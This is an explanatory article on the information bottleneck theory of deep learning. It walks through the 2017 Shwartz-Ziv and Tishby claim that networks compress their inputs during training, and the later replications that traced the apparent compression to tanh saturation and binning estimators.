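# Do deep networks compress their inputs during training? How disputes over mechanistic claims about deep networks have been settled

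## What it means for a network to compress its input

According to the information bottleneck theory of deep learning, a neural network learns by keeping the part of its input that helps predict the right answer and discarding the rest. The theory uses this discarding to explain why the network also performs well on new data. The idea comes from a 1999 paper on data compression. *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) reported observing the discarding during training, but other researchers have disputed what its plots recorded. In this debate, a layer inside a network "compresses" its input when the layer's output carries fewer bits of information about which input the network received.

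### Layers, activation functions and training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input X into a guess at a label Y. In an example from Hanada's *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), X is a colour photograph of 100 × 100 pixels, which comes to 30,000 numbers, and Y is 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog. The network computes its guess in layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the layer before it, forms weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum and applies a fixed function σ to the results:

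Tₖ = σ(WₖTₖ₋₁ + bₖ), with T₀ = X.

Here Wₖ holds the weights of layer k and bₖ holds its constants. The list Tₖ is the layer's hidden representation of the input, and each entry is the output of one neuron. The activation function σ cannot be a straight line because, as *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) points out, a stack of straight-line layers is equivalent to one straight-line function, however many layers it has.

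Two activation functions recur throughout the dispute. The hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and flattens at both ends. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs zero for any negative number and leaves positive numbers unchanged. *Activation Functions and the Vanishing Gradient*, a university course chapter, dates the spread of tanh to the 1990s and that of ReLU to about 2011. When a neuron's summed input rises from 3 to 4, a ReLU neuron's output also rises from 3 to 4, but a tanh neuron's output rises only from 0.995 to 0.999. The tanh neuron is then saturated, meaning that its output is on a flat end of the curve and hardly responds to the input. A tanh neuron can saturate at either end, while a ReLU neuron's curve is flat only for negative inputs.

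Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's predictions are from the true labels. At each step, the training algorithm computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change in the weights alters the loss fastest, and uses it to adjust the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Full-batch gradient descent computes the gradient from the entire training set. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch of examples at each step, which takes less computation but makes the direction vary from batch to batch. Both methods can bring the training error to zero and still produce networks that perform differently on new data, according to the 2019 review *Mean-field inference methods for neural networks*.

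Generalisation is a network's performance on new data. A network could in principle memorise every training example and fail on everything else, so practitioners test it on data held back from training. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, define the generalisation error as the expected gap between the loss over the whole data distribution and the average loss on the training set. When the information bottleneck theory appeared, it was an open question why this gap stays small in large networks, and much of the theory's appeal came from offering an answer.

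### Counting information in bits

Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)),

with the sum running over all possible values. When the values are equally likely, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of their number. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, explain the quantity through the game of twenty questions: with the best strategy, the average number of yes-or-no questions that it takes to identify X lies between H(X) and H(X) + 1. For 4,096 equally likely inputs, each question can halve the field, and twelve halvings leave a single input. The entropy is 12 bits.

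The conditional entropy H(X|T) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows T. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T).

The mutual information between X and T is zero when the two are independent. It is also symmetric, so knowing either variable reduces uncertainty about the other by the same amount.

Suppose a layer sends half of the 4,096 inputs to one output and half to another. Someone who sees the output still can't tell which of 2,048 equally likely inputs produced it. That is 11 bits of uncertainty, so the layer has kept 12 − 11 = 1 bit. A layer that gives every input its own output leaves no uncertainty and keeps all 12 bits. The amount kept depends on the sizes of the groups as well as their number. A layer that sends one input to one output and the other 4,095 to another also has two possible outputs, but it keeps only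 about 0.003 bits because its output is almost always the same.

Information about the label, I(T;Y), follows the same formula with Y in place of X. Suppose half of the 4,096 inputs show cats and half show dogs. A layer that splits them into cats and dogs keeps 1 bit about the input and 1 bit about the label. A layer that splits them into two equal groups by background brightness also keeps 1 bit about the input, but keeps nothing about the label if cats and dogs are equally common in both groups.

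The theory relies on two properties of mutual information. One is that invertible transformations leave it unchanged. Suppose a layer keeps all 4,096 inputs distinct and the next step multiplies every output by 0.001. The outputs are now close to zero, but multiplying by 1,000 recovers them, so the layer still holds 12 bits. Because mutual information doesn't depend on distance, the outputs for all the cats could be very close together and I(X;T) would not fall, provided that no two outputs coincided exactly.

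Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw this property as an advantage because it lets researchers compare networks whose individual neurons encode quite different features. They also acknowledged a serious drawback. Randomly reshuffling the inputs does not change the mutual information, so mutual information alone cannot distinguish a simple classification rule from a very complicated one. They addressed this by treating the rule as slightly noisy, with label probabilities that change gradually near the boundary between classes.

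The other property is the data processing inequality: no processing of T, random or deterministic, can add information about X that T did not already contain. Each layer of a network computes its output from the previous layer alone, so the inequality applies all the way down the stack:

H(X) ≥ I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂) ≥ … and I(X;Y) ≥ I(T₁;Y) ≥ I(T₂;Y) ≥ …

If the third layer of a network gives two photographs the same representation, the fourth layer cannot distinguish them. Later layers therefore never contain more information about the input than earlier ones. This weak form of compression with depth is a theorem, but it compares layers of one network at one moment. It doesn't limit how I(X;T₃), the information the third layer contains about the input, changes during training. The 2017 claim was about that change, and only measurement could support it.

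### The bottleneck objective

*The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) defines which information in a signal is relevant. In its running example, speech, a transcript has entropy orders of magnitude lower than the sound wave but still preserves the words. Rate distortion theory, the standard theory of lossy compression, can explain why the transcript is a good summary only if someone first specifies which errors count as serious, and nobody knows the correct specification for speech. Tishby and colleagues avoided this problem by introducing a second variable, Y, and defining the relevant information in the signal X as whatever helps to predict Y. If Y is the words, the speaker's identity is irrelevant. Choosing the speaker's identity as Y would instead make most of the wording irrelevant.

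Their method looks for a summary T of X, possibly with some randomness in the assignment, that minimises

I(X;T) − βI(T;Y).

The first term charges for every bit kept about the input and the second gives credit for every bit kept about the label. The positive number β sets the exchange rate between them. At β = 0 label information earns nothing, and the best summary sends every input to a single point. As β grows, the method accepts more and more detail in exchange for a better prediction. With the 4,096 photographs the arithmetic is short:

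| What the layer does | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends every input to one output | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Splits the inputs into cats and dogs | 1 | 1 | 1 − β |
| Splits them evenly by background | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Keeps every input distinct | 12 | 1 | 12 − β |

The empty summary has the lowest score when β is below 1, and the split into cats and dogs does when β is above 1. Keeping every input distinct is never best, because it retains 11 more bits than the split without adding information about the label. The example is unusually simple because each photograph determines its label. When an input only makes a label more or less probable, finer groupings add information about the label, and the best summary gradually becomes finer as β rises. In the general solution, the probability of assigning input x to summary t is proportional to p(t)·exp(−β·D), where D measures the mismatch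 (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the label probabilities given x and those given t. The solution therefore groups inputs that support similar predictions.

Statisticians already called the ideal summary a minimal sufficient statistic. A statistic is any summary computed from data, and it is sufficient if it keeps all the data's information about the quantity of interest. Someone estimating a coin's bias from 20 tosses can ignore the order of the results and keep only the number of heads, which reduces more than a million possible sequences to 21 possible counts. The full sequence is also sufficient, but the count is minimal because merging any two counts would lose information about the bias. In the bottleneck's terms, T is sufficient when I(T;Y) = I(X;Y), and minimal when no other sufficient summary has a smaller I(X;T).

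Convenient summaries of this kind exist only for special families of probability distributions, which do not include the distribution of photographs. As Goldfeld and Polyanskiy explain, the bottleneck objective relaxes the classical notion by allowing the summary to involve randomness and to lose a little information about the label in exchange for a large reduction in the information it keeps about the input.

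### The 2015 application to networks

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proposed that each layer of a deep network is such a summary. A layer's quality would then depend on two numbers, its information about the input and its information about the label, and researchers could compare both with the best values possible for any summary of the same data. This comparison works for every layer, whereas ordinary measures of error apply only to the network's final output. They wrote that each layer should keep as much information as possible about the label and as little as possible about the layer before it.

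They used an earlier mathematical bound to link compression to generalisation. Suppose a representation can take K different values and one estimates its information about the label from n examples. The true information can then be lower than the estimate by an amount of the order of K·|Y|/√n, where |Y| is the number of classes. They replaced K by 2^I(X;T), roughly the number of groups into which the layer sorts its inputs. Each additional bit about the input doubles K, so n must quadruple to keep the bound the same. Under this bound, a layer that keeps 12 bits needs about four million times as many examples as one that keeps 1 bit. They concluded that compression is "necessary for generalization."

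The argument does not support so strong a conclusion, because the bound limits only the worst-case error, and a layer with a poor bound may still generalise well. The 2015 paper described good representations but did not establish that ordinary training produces them. It contained no experiment, and its plot of a network's layers showed a hypothesised path. Tishby and Zaslavsky saw no reason to believe that existing training algorithms would reach the optimum, and they hoped for new ones that would move the layers closer to it.

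### How to read an information plane

Most of the later evidence appears on a chart called the information plane. Its horizontal axis is I(X;T), the information a layer retains about the input, and its vertical axis is I(T;Y), the information the layer retains about the label. Each point represents one layer at one moment of training. In the photograph example, a layer that keeps everything is at (12, 1), an ideal classifier at (1, 1), the useless split by background at (1, 0), and a layer with constant output at (0, 0).

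No layer can lie above the height I(X;Y), because it cannot contain more information about the label than the input does. The bottleneck objective sets a tighter limit, a curve that gives the most label information possible for each amount of input information. Its slope at any point is 1/β, so it climbs steeply at first and then levels off as each further bit about the input adds less information about the label. The data processing inequality implies that, at any given moment, a deeper layer never lies to the right of a shallower one or above it.

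Each point moves as the network trains. Upward movement means that the layer is gaining information about the label, and researchers call a period of this the fitting phase. Leftward movement means that the layer is losing information about the input, and a sustained period of this is the compression phase. A layer that goes through both in turn moves up and then left. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020), a review of the field, attributes the chart's popularity to the enticing idea that one could see from it why a network generalises well.

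The points on published charts are estimates. In a deterministic network, which always gives the same hidden representation for the same input, the true I(X;T) is often infinite or constant throughout training, so the path on the chart also depends on the estimation method.

### Compression as a mechanism

The claim that networks compress can be stronger or weaker, depending on what it means. Engineers can add the bottleneck objective to a network's loss, and the network then compresses because training rewards it. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe a system of this type that generalised better than the conventionally trained networks its developers compared it with. This result shows that compression can be useful, but not whether a network compresses when its loss doesn't reward it. A weaker, purely descriptive reading is that a given network's path on the information plane bends to the left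 when measured in a given way.

The claim becomes mechanistic when it includes a process, a cause and an effect. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby claim that I(X;T) falls over most of training, that the random fluctuation of stochastic gradient descent causes this fall, and that the fall leads to good generalisation. Researchers can test the process by measuring the same layers with a different estimator or by replacing tanh with ReLU. They can test the cause by training with full-batch gradient descent, which removes the random batches. If those batches cause the compression, it should weaken or vanish. If compression improves generalisation, networks that compress less should do worse on new data, other things being equal. The claim could pass some of these tests and fail others, since a network might compress for a reason unrelated to noise, or compress and gain nothing by it.

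## The 2017 experiment and the claims drawn from it

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby tested the 2015 theory on a problem small enough for them to know every possible input and the exact probability of its label. They drew five conclusions:

- Training has a fitting phase followed by a compression phase.
- Compression is largely responsible for the absence of overfitting, the learning of quirks in the training examples that don't carry over to new data.
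- The randomness of stochastic gradient descent causes the compression.
- Trained layers end up close to the theoretical optimum.
- Extra layers shorten training.

They measured some of these directly and supported others mainly by argument.

### The task and the network

Each input was a string of 12 binary digits recording which of 12 points spread over a sphere were on. The 2¹² = 4,096 possible patterns were equally likely, so the input had 12 bits of entropy. The label followed a rule that gives the same answer however the sphere is rotated. By the researchers' count, the patterns form 64 groups whose members are rotations of one another, and the group alone determines the probability of each label. An ideal summary of the input therefore needs at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits, and any further information a layer keeps about the input is irrelevant to the task.

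To generate the labels, they computed a number for each pattern, subtracted a threshold, and used a steep S-shaped curve to convert the result into the probability that the label was 1. Patterns whose numbers were near the threshold could therefore receive either label. The two labels were about equally common, and the input carried about 0.99 bits of information about the label, just short of the 1-bit maximum for two classes.

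The network was fully connected, meaning that each neuron received the output of every neuron in the layer before it. The layers had 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons. All used tanh except the last, which used the sigmoid, a similar curve that runs from 0 to 1. The researchers used stochastic gradient descent to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which penalises a network for giving the correct label a low probability. The loss had no term favouring small weights or simple representations, so any compression had to come from ordinary training. They trained 50 networks, each from different random starting weights and on a different random selection of patterns.

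### From neuron outputs to bits

To estimate the information in a layer, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and replaced each neuron's output with the bin that contained it. Two inputs counted as having the same representation if, for every neuron in the layer, their outputs fell in the same bin. In a layer of three neurons, for example, the outputs (0.95, −0.21, 0.41) and (0.99, −0.25, 0.44) count as identical, although the network passes different numbers to its next layer.

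Because the network is deterministic, each input lands in one combination of bins. The estimate of I(X;T) is therefore the entropy of the combinations, which falls as inputs begin to share them. A layer of 12 neurons has more than 10¹⁷ possible combinations, but a layer of two has only 900, so many of the 4,096 inputs must share one.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby calculated I(T;Y), the vertical axis of the information plane, from the true label probabilities of all 4,096 patterns instead of the labels in the training sample. They therefore read it as a measure of generalisation. It is only a loose measure for their main experiment, because each network trained on 85% of the patterns and so had already seen most of those used in the calculation.

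### Two phases of training

Before training, the layers near the input were at the top right of the information plane, because their random weights preserved most of the information. The layers near the output were at the bottom left, because each random layer lost some of the information that reached it. Over the first few hundred epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the layers moved up and to the right as they gained information about both the label and the input. They then turned and drifted slowly to the left. After 9,000 epochs, the deep layers held nearly as much information about the label as the early ones, but less about the input than at the turn.

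The 50 networks followed very similar paths, so the researchers averaged the paths. The compression phase began at about epoch 350 of 10,000 and took up more than 95% of training.

The rise in label information was expected, because minimising the loss produces it, but the later fall in input information needed an explanation. The researchers looked for shrinking weights or vanishing connections, either of which might have simplified the layers. They found neither, and the overall size of the weights grew considerably during training.

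The compression varied by layer, and the leftward movement was clearest in the narrower layers closer to the output. In a separate comparison of networks of different depths, the first hidden layer, with 12 neurons, stayed in the top right corner in the deeper networks and lost no information about the input or the label. The paper also states that all hidden layers eventually compress if training lasts long enough, which is hard to reconcile with that plot.

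### Training-set size and overfitting

The researchers repeated the experiment with 5%, 45% and 85% of the patterns, or about 205, 1,843 and 3,482 examples. The fitting phase looked much the same with the smallest and largest samples, but the compression phase differed. With 85% of the patterns, label information mostly kept rising while input information fell. With 5%, the layers lost a significant amount of label information as they compressed. The researchers described this as overfitting to the small sample, attributed it largely to the compression phase, and noted that stopping training early could avoid it.

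This result complicates the researchers' stated suspicion that compression prevents overfitting. The two are compatible if a network discards whatever looks irrelevant in its training data, since with only 205 examples some useful distinctions would look irrelevant too. Compression would then help only when the sample is large enough. The experiment also did not include networks that fitted the same data equally well without compressing, so it could not show that compression was the reason the large-sample networks did well. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the doctoral thesis of the paper's first author, contains a revised version of the study that makes the weaker suggestion that compression helps to avoid overfitting.

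Another set of runs used training samples from 3% to 85% of the patterns and recorded where each layer finished. Each layer's finishing points lay along a smooth line, and larger samples moved them up towards the theoretical limit. The early layers hardly changed. The middle layers kept more information about the input when they had more data, which the researchers attributed to more details of the input becoming relevant to the label. So better performance did not always go with a smaller I(X;T).

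### How gradient noise might cause compression

The proposed cause begins with the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio, which is the gradient's average over the random batches divided by its standard deviation from one batch to the next. The researchers tracked both quantities. If the average for one weight is 10 and the standard deviation is 1, practically every batch pushes the weight the same way. If the average falls to 0.1 while the standard deviation stays at 1, and the values follow a bell curve, about 54% of batches push one way and 46% the other.

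Early in training, the average gradients were much larger than their fluctuations, and the researchers called this the drift phase. At about epoch 350, the fluctuations became larger than the averages, and the diffusion phase began. The researchers expected this reversal in general, because the average gradient shrinks once a network has fitted most of its training examples. The reversal coincided with the leftward turn in the information plane.

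The rest of the explanation is theoretical. If the updates are mostly noise, the weights should wander like a particle in Brownian motion, but only where the training error stays low. A Fokker–Planck equation describes how the probability of finding such a particle in each place changes over time. Given long enough, the probabilities settle into a stationary distribution, which in this account is the maximum-entropy distribution, the most spread-out one compatible with a low training error. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby then claimed that maximising the entropy of the weights also maximises H(X|T), the remaining uncertainty about the input. If so, I(X;T) must fall, because H(X) is fixed at 12 bits.

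| Step | Support in the 2017 paper |
|---|---|
| The gradient's signal-to-noise ratio falls | Measured in every layer |
| The weights diffuse at random within the limit set by the training error | Argued from the gradient measurements |
| The weights approach a maximum-entropy distribution | Argued from the theory of diffusion |
| H(X\|T) rises to its maximum | Asserted as a consequence of the previous step |
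| I(X;T) falls | Measured with 30 bins per neuron |

The measurements cover the two ends of this chain, but the step between them, from noisy gradients to random diffusion, is an inference. A low signal-to-noise ratio doesn't show that a weight's long-term movement is mostly random. A small push that keeps its direction adds up in proportion to the number of steps, while random pushes add up only in proportion to the square root of that number. In the example with an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, the steady movement catches up with the random movement after 100 steps.

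The next step also needs assumptions about the noise. The standard maximum-entropy result applies to noise that is equally strong in every direction and at every point. The paper's own measurements suggested that noise levels differed between layers and changed over time. The paper offered the differences between layers as a possible reason why the layers stopped at different places in the information plane, but left the question open.

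The step from weights to inputs is the least secure. The entropy of the weights measures how widely the possible trained networks vary, whereas H(X|T) measures uncertainty about the inputs of a single network. The paper does not derive a connection between them, and Saxe, Bansal and colleagues later rejected the connection in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019).

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby promised a rigorous analysis elsewhere. The 2022 thesis includes a formal version, which uses a Gaussian approximation to bound the information in a layer. It also reports a test with different batch sizes, in which the epoch when the gradients became noisy was linked to the epoch when compression began. This is better evidence than a single coincidence in timing, although both events could still depend on how quickly the network fits its training data.

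Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed much of deep learning's success to the noise in stochastic gradient descent. They gave this noise "a new, perhaps much more important role" in producing efficient representations, whereas researchers had usually valued it for helping training escape poor solutions. They thought this mechanism needed several layers. They also inferred that a huge number of different weight settings perform almost equally well, and concluded that interpreting single weights or neurons can be meaningless.

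### Distance from the theoretical optimum

The 2017 experiment suggested that ordinary training came very close to the bottleneck limit, although Tishby and Zaslavsky had seen no reason in 2015 to expect it to reach that limit. Because the researchers knew the full distribution of inputs and labels, they could compute the curve of best possible trade-offs and compare the trained layers with it. Averaged over the 50 networks, five layers lay on or near the curve.

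They also checked whether the layers sorted inputs as the theory prescribes. For each layer, they put the label probabilities associated with each binned representation into the bottleneck formula to calculate the ideal assignment of inputs to representations for any value of β, the weight on prediction relative to compression. They then chose the β whose ideal assignment best matched the real one. The chosen values decreased from layer to layer, so the assignments in deeper layers resembled ideal ones that favor compression more. The slope of the theoretical curve at each layer's position also matched 1/β, as the theory requires.

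The formula took its label probabilities from the trained layer, so a good match shows that the layer's sorting of inputs is consistent with its prediction of labels. The closeness to the independently calculated curve is stronger evidence. But both checks depend on the 30 bins. Tishby and Zaslavsky had written that getting closer to the limit requires random mappings between layers, but the 2017 network had no such randomness when it processed an input.

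### Why extra layers might shorten training

For the claim about depth, the researchers trained networks with one to six hidden layers on 80% of the patterns, again with 50 repetitions each. The first hidden layer had 12 neurons, and each later layer had two fewer than the one before. The network with one hidden layer had not reached a good level of information about the label after 10,000 epochs. With six hidden layers, the output layer held all the relevant information within 400 epochs. Networks with five or six hidden layers reached their final positions in about half as many epochs as a network with four. During the compression phase, the layers nearest the output compressed before the earlier ones.

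The explanation again relies on diffusion. In simple diffusion, entropy grows with the logarithm of time, so a layer that has to compress by an amount ΔI needs on the order of exp(ΔI/D) epochs, where D is a constant that sets the speed of diffusion. Several layers can divide the compression, each starting from the already compressed output of the one before. With D = 1, one layer needs about e⁸ ≈ 2,981 epochs to compress by 8 units, while four layers that compress by 2 units each need about 4e² ≈ 30 in total. Each epoch takes more computation in a deeper network, but only in proportion to the number of layers. The formal version in the thesis predicts a smaller saving, which grows as a power of the number of layers.

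Diffusion may not explain most of the measured speed-up. In the main experiment, diffusion began at about epoch 350. If it began at a similar time in the six-layer network, that network gained nearly all its information about the labels during the fitting phase, before diffusion could have had much effect.

### How far the result was meant to extend

The researchers used only small problems with known distributions because they could calculate the information values directly. They expected the same behaviour, but sharper, in larger networks. They called the two phases an apparently general property of stochastic gradient descent, but added that "it should be verified on larger problems".

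They made two further checks. The first used a committee machine, a standard test problem in which several simple units vote on the label, with a rule that lacked spherical symmetry. The paths in the information plane and the change in the gradients were very similar to those in the main experiment, though compression was faster. The second used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They measured only the gradients, found the same shift from drift to diffusion, and argued that this was enough for compression to occur. They did not measure the information in the MNIST network's layers, which would have required a more sophisticated estimator, so their evidence from a realistic task depended on the disputed link between gradient noise and compression.

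Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby concluded that compression and convergence to the bottleneck limit could explain the success of deep learning if their findings held for general networks and tasks. They also argued that training could be made more efficient by replacing stochastic gradient descent with a simpler random search during the diffusion phase, which took up most of the epochs.

In his survey, Geiger lists the 2017 study under one activation function (tanh), one training method (stochastic gradient descent) and one estimator (binning). *IDNNs*, the software library for the experiment, lets users set the number of bins and the batch size, and switch from tanh to ReLU.

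## Repeating the experiment with one part changed

Saxe and colleagues repeated the 2017 experiment with other activation functions, training methods and estimators, first in a 2018 conference paper and then in an extended version in 2019. The compression phase disappeared when they replaced tanh with ReLU, but remained when they removed the random batches. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy note that the team knew binning does not measure the true information in a deterministic network, and kept it mainly so that they could compare the new plots with the old ones.

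### From tanh to ReLU

Saxe and colleagues first reproduced the original result. Using code from Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, they trained the same tanh network on random batches of 256 patterns and sorted each neuron's output into 30 bins. The layers again gained information about the input and then lost it.

They then put ReLU in every layer except the last, which kept its two sigmoid neurons. A ReLU neuron's output has no upper limit, so bins between −1 and 1 would miss most of it. They therefore trained the network first, found the smallest and largest outputs from any point in training, and divided that range into 100 equal bins. With these bins, the measured information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer, and only the sigmoid output layer showed compression.

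Histograms of the neurons' outputs suggested a reason. In the tanh network, the outputs of the last three layers eventually piled up in the top and bottom bins, near −1 and 1. In the ReLU layers, a roughly constant share of outputs stayed at zero while the rest spread over an ever wider range. The ReLU network's sigmoid output layer also moved towards its limits, 0 and 1, but it is an imperfect control because training pushes an output layer towards those values whatever happens in the earlier layers.

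The experiment that replaced tanh with ReLU also changed the binning, from 30 bins over a fixed range to 100 over the observed range, so the activation function was not the only difference. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, repeated both experiments with 30, 100 and 256 bins, averaging 50 runs of each. In the tanh network, both phases remained visible at every bin count, at least in the layers whose curves did not overlap. The ReLU network showed no compression with 100 bins. With 30 bins, its estimated label information no longer fell steadily from layer to layer, as the data processing inequality requires of true information, so those estimates were unreliable. The number of bins therefore doesn't explain why the tanh network compressed and the ReLU network did not.

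The range of the bins was still open to dispute. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied during peer review that their critics had estimated the information incorrectly. In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell later fitted the bins to each layer and epoch. They found compression in some ReLU networks, but not on average.

### Other data, estimators and activation functions

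A network with a few dozen neurons and 4,096 possible inputs might behave unusually, so Saxe and colleagues repeated the comparison on the handwritten digits of MNIST. This network took in 784 pixel values and had layers of 1,024, 20, 20, 20 and 10 neurons. They kept three layers narrow because their estimator is more accurate for layers with few neurons. The tanh layers compressed, but in the ReLU network only the final layer of sigmoid neurons did, as in the small task. The calculation required a lot of computation, so these results come from a single training run, compared with 50 for the small task.

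For MNIST they used a kernel density estimator, which replaces the bins with imaginary noise. It treats every neuron's output as if it carried a small random error with variance σ², so that inputs with nearly equal outputs become hard to tell apart. If a layer produces the outputs h₁, …, h_P for P different inputs, the estimate (strictly, an upper bound) is

I(X;T) ≈ −(1/P) Σᵢ log₂[(1/P) Σⱼ exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)].

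When all the outputs lie far apart compared with σ, only the j = i term in each inner sum is sizeable, and the estimate reaches its maximum of log₂ P, which is 13.3 bits for the 10,000 test images. When all the outputs coincide, the estimate is zero. On the original 12-bit task, with σ² = 0.1, this method gave the same contrast between tanh and ReLU, although the tanh layers compressed less than they had with bins.

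The third method, a nearest-neighbour estimator developed by Kraskov and colleagues, calculates a layer's entropy from the distance between each output and its closest neighbours. If the imaginary noise has the same strength everywhere, this entropy differs from I(X;T) only by a constant, so the two rise and fall together. The entropy fell in several tanh layers but in none of the ReLU layers.

The agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence than it may seem. Geiger explains that binning and kernel density estimates both depend on how close together the outputs are relative to a fixed scale, which is the bin width for binning and σ for kernel density estimates. The nearest-neighbour method uses distances directly. All three could therefore respond to the same crowding of outputs, whether or not the network had lost any information.

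Tanh and ReLU differ in more than saturation, so testing two other activation functions helped isolate the property that mattered. Softsign, x/(1 + |x|), flattens at both ends like tanh, but more slowly. At a summed input of 4, softsign reaches 0.8, while tanh reaches 0.999. Softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), is a smoothed ReLU that keeps rising for positive inputs. With the kernel density estimator, the softsign network compressed modestly and the softplus network did not compress at all. Networks thus compressed more when their activation function saturated more strongly at both ends.

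### A network with one hidden neuron

To explain the pattern, Saxe and colleagues analysed a network of three neurons: one for the input, one hidden and one for the output. The input X is a single number drawn from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The hidden neuron multiplies X by a weight w and applies tanh, and the analyst sorts the result into one of 30 equal bins between −1 and 1:

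T = bin(tanh(wX)).

As in the 2017 measurements, I(X;T) is the entropy of the binned output, and here one can calculate it exactly from the probability pᵢ that an input lands in bin i:

I(X;T) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, with pᵢ = Φ(tanh⁻¹(bᵢ₊₁)/w) − Φ(tanh⁻¹(bᵢ)/w).

Here bᵢ and bᵢ₊₁ are the edges of the bin, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The result depends only on w:

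| Weight w | Inputs in the two end bins | I(X;T) in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost none | 2.64 |
| 1 | 9% | 4.88 |
| 10 | 87% | 2.04 |
| 100 | 99% | 1.15 |

At w = 0.1 the neuron's outputs stay close to zero, where tanh is almost a straight line, and nearly all of them fall in the ten middle bins. At w = 1 they spread over the whole range, and the information comes close to log₂ 30 ≈ 4.91 bits, the most that 30 bins can hold. Larger weights push the outputs toward the ends. The top bin begins at 14/15, or about 0.933, which tanh reaches when its summed input is 1.68. With w = 10, every X above 0.168, or 43% of all inputs, lands in that bin. Another 43% land in the bottom bin, and the other 28 bins share 13%. As w grows without limit, the middle bins empty and T depends only on the sign of X. Positive and negative X are equally likely, so the information approaches 1 bit.

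ReLU outputs zero for the half of the inputs that are negative, so they all land in the bin that contains zero. The outputs for the other half spread out in proportion to w. If the bin width stays fixed, doubling w doubles the number of bins these outputs cover and so adds one bit to their entropy. Because they come from only half of the inputs, I(X;T) rises by half a bit with each doubling once w is large. That is about 1.7 bits for each tenfold increase, and I(X;T) has no upper limit as w grows.

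In a real network, training increases the weights, which corresponds to increasing w. Networks usually start with small weights, and a tanh network with small weights can compute little more than a linear function of its input. To learn a nonlinear rule, the network needs weights large enough to move at least some neurons off the straight part of the tanh curve. Saxe and colleagues found that the weights grew in their networks, as Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had found in theirs. In the three-neuron model, weight growth is enough to make the estimate fall.

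The same growth can also explain the initial rise in input information. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, suggest that ordinary networks begin with low information estimates because small initial weights produce small outputs, which occupy only a few bins. In their own networks, whose neurons output only 0 or 1, random initial weights produce varied output patterns from the start. In the examples they plotted, input information was highest in the first epoch.

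Saturation could also explain why the compression phase lasts as long as it does. The gradients that pass through saturated neurons are small, which slows learning. In this account, saturation causes both the slow training and the compression, and neither requires diffusion.

The model has only one hidden neuron, so it leaves out other ways a layer might lose information. Several neurons could come to respond almost identically, or a layer could be insensitive to some combinations of its inputs. Saxe and colleagues looked for such effects in larger linear networks, which have no activation function to saturate, and found no overall compression. The one-neuron model still shows that the estimate can fall without any loss of information. For any nonzero w, tanh(wX) takes a different value for each X, so one could recover X exactly from the neuron's output, and the fall from 4.88 to 1.15 bits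 comes entirely from the bins.

### Training without random batches

Saxe and colleagues tested whether the noise in stochastic gradient descent causes compression. They trained tanh and ReLU networks on the original task, both with stochastic gradient descent and with full-batch gradient descent, which lacks this noise. With both methods, the tanh networks compressed strongly and the ReLU networks did not. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy suspect that the published panels for the two tanh networks were swapped, but this would not affect the conclusion because both panels show compression.

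The noise is therefore not necessary for compression, but it might still affect how much occurs. Geiger cites a study in which stochastic gradient descent compressed the output layer more than Adam, another training algorithm, did. He concludes only that such noise is not the sole cause of compression.

The 2017 explanation also relied on the drop in the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio, which had coincided with the start of compression. Saxe and colleagues measured this ratio in their networks and found that it dropped sharply in the tanh networks, in the ReLU networks that did not compress, in both MNIST networks and in a linear network with one hidden neuron. In the linear network, the first weight kept growing, so the estimated information could not fall.

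The researchers attribute the drop in the ratio of the gradient's average to its standard deviation to the average shrinking as the network nears the minimum of the loss. Early in training, almost every example's gradient leads to the same changes, such as increasing the small initial weights, so the average is large. At the minimum, the average is zero by definition, but the gradients of individual examples still differ. For example, gradients of +1 and −1 have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The ratio, calculated across individual examples, dropped even in the linear network trained with full batches, where differences between examples never made the weights fluctuate. Optimisation researchers had already described two such stages, sometimes as a search followed by convergence, without connecting them to compression.

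Compression occurred in tanh networks trained without random batches, and the change in the gradients occurred in ReLU networks without compression, so each can occur without the other. They may have coincided in the original experiment simply because, by the time a tanh network has fitted its training data, its average gradient is small and its weights have grown large enough to saturate its neurons.

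Saxe and colleagues also objected to the diffusion argument's inference that uncertainty about the weights implies uncertainty about the inputs. Even if noise spreads the weights as widely as a low training error allows, that spread is across training runs and need not raise H(X|T) within any one trained network.

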